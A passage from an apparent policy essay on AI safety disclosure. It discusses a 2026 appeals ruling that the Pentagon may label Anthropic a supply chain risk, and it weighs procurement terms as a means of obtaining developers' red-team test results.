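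Anthropic argued that the statute covers only malicious manipulation. Katsas disagreed, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found that the company's public statements didn't cause it, a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding. The court also held that urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing, since war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

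Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, contractors covered by the act may have to find out where their government work uses Anthropic's products, report it, and stop using them if the department tells them to. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, so the disability agency can still buy an assistant that runs on it.

### What the case means for disclosure

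Anthropic's dispute with the government was about restrictions on use, not a refusal to hand over test results, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of the rulings mentions no confidential safety report. The government treated Anthropic this way without any disclosure law, so the case doesn't show that a duty to report would make such treatment more likely.

A developer's candor can be used against it. The appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's own acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude, and on its stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy. A system card that carefully lists what a model will refuse to do could serve as similar evidence, so developers may respond by writing vaguer documents. They would have less reason to worry about standing out if the law required all of them to disclose the same facts.

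Congress could also limit what officials do with the reports by requiring a written finding, notice to the company and a chance to reply before any agency uses a safety report to exclude a developer from government work. It can't sensibly forbid agencies to act on the reports, because the disability agency has to be free to reject a model that obeys hidden instructions. The FRONTIER Act has some protection of this kind for its emergency powers, including administrative review and limited court review. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the June draft would have ordered a study of informal government pressure on AI companies. A study alone seems too little after the Anthropic case.

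### Buying power as a lever

Agencies might get much of this information without a new law by requiring it as a condition of sale. OMB could rewrite its purchasing memoranda to require red-team results for any model in a high-impact use. GSA could collect the results once for each model and share them with every agency that has a suitable need. A developer that has already written the report could supply it with little extra work, and could lose the whole civilian government as a customer if it refused.

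Contract terms are also easier to defend constitutionally, because a company that dislikes them can decline the sale. The government still can't use a contract to control a company's speech on unrelated matters. A department can clearly ask for test results on the model it is buying, but it can't require the company to promise not to criticize the department's AI strategy.

Agencies have less bargaining power when there are few suppliers. Sacks describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier. If both refused a contract term requiring them to disclose test results, an agency would have to drop the term or buy a less capable product. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms with a $200 million contract at stake, and the Pentagon could not get it to accept them. Developers will probably object less to sharing test results than to dropping their limits on weapons and surveillance, so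 agencies may do better than the Pentagon did, and they would do better still by asking for the results together.

A contract also covers only what the agency is buying. The disability agency could demand results for the model in its claims assistant, but it would have little basis for asking about a stronger model that the developer uses only internally. Several of the worst incidents began with such models. The developer's duty to share results also ends when the contract does. An official who urgently needs the product may waive the requirement, and people outside the agency might not notice.

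Some developers don't sell to the US government. A vendor might build an agency's AI assistant on a free Chinese model whose developer neither has nor wants an American contract. The agency could protect its own claimants by refusing to buy the assistant, but the developer would still have no reason to send its test results to the US government.
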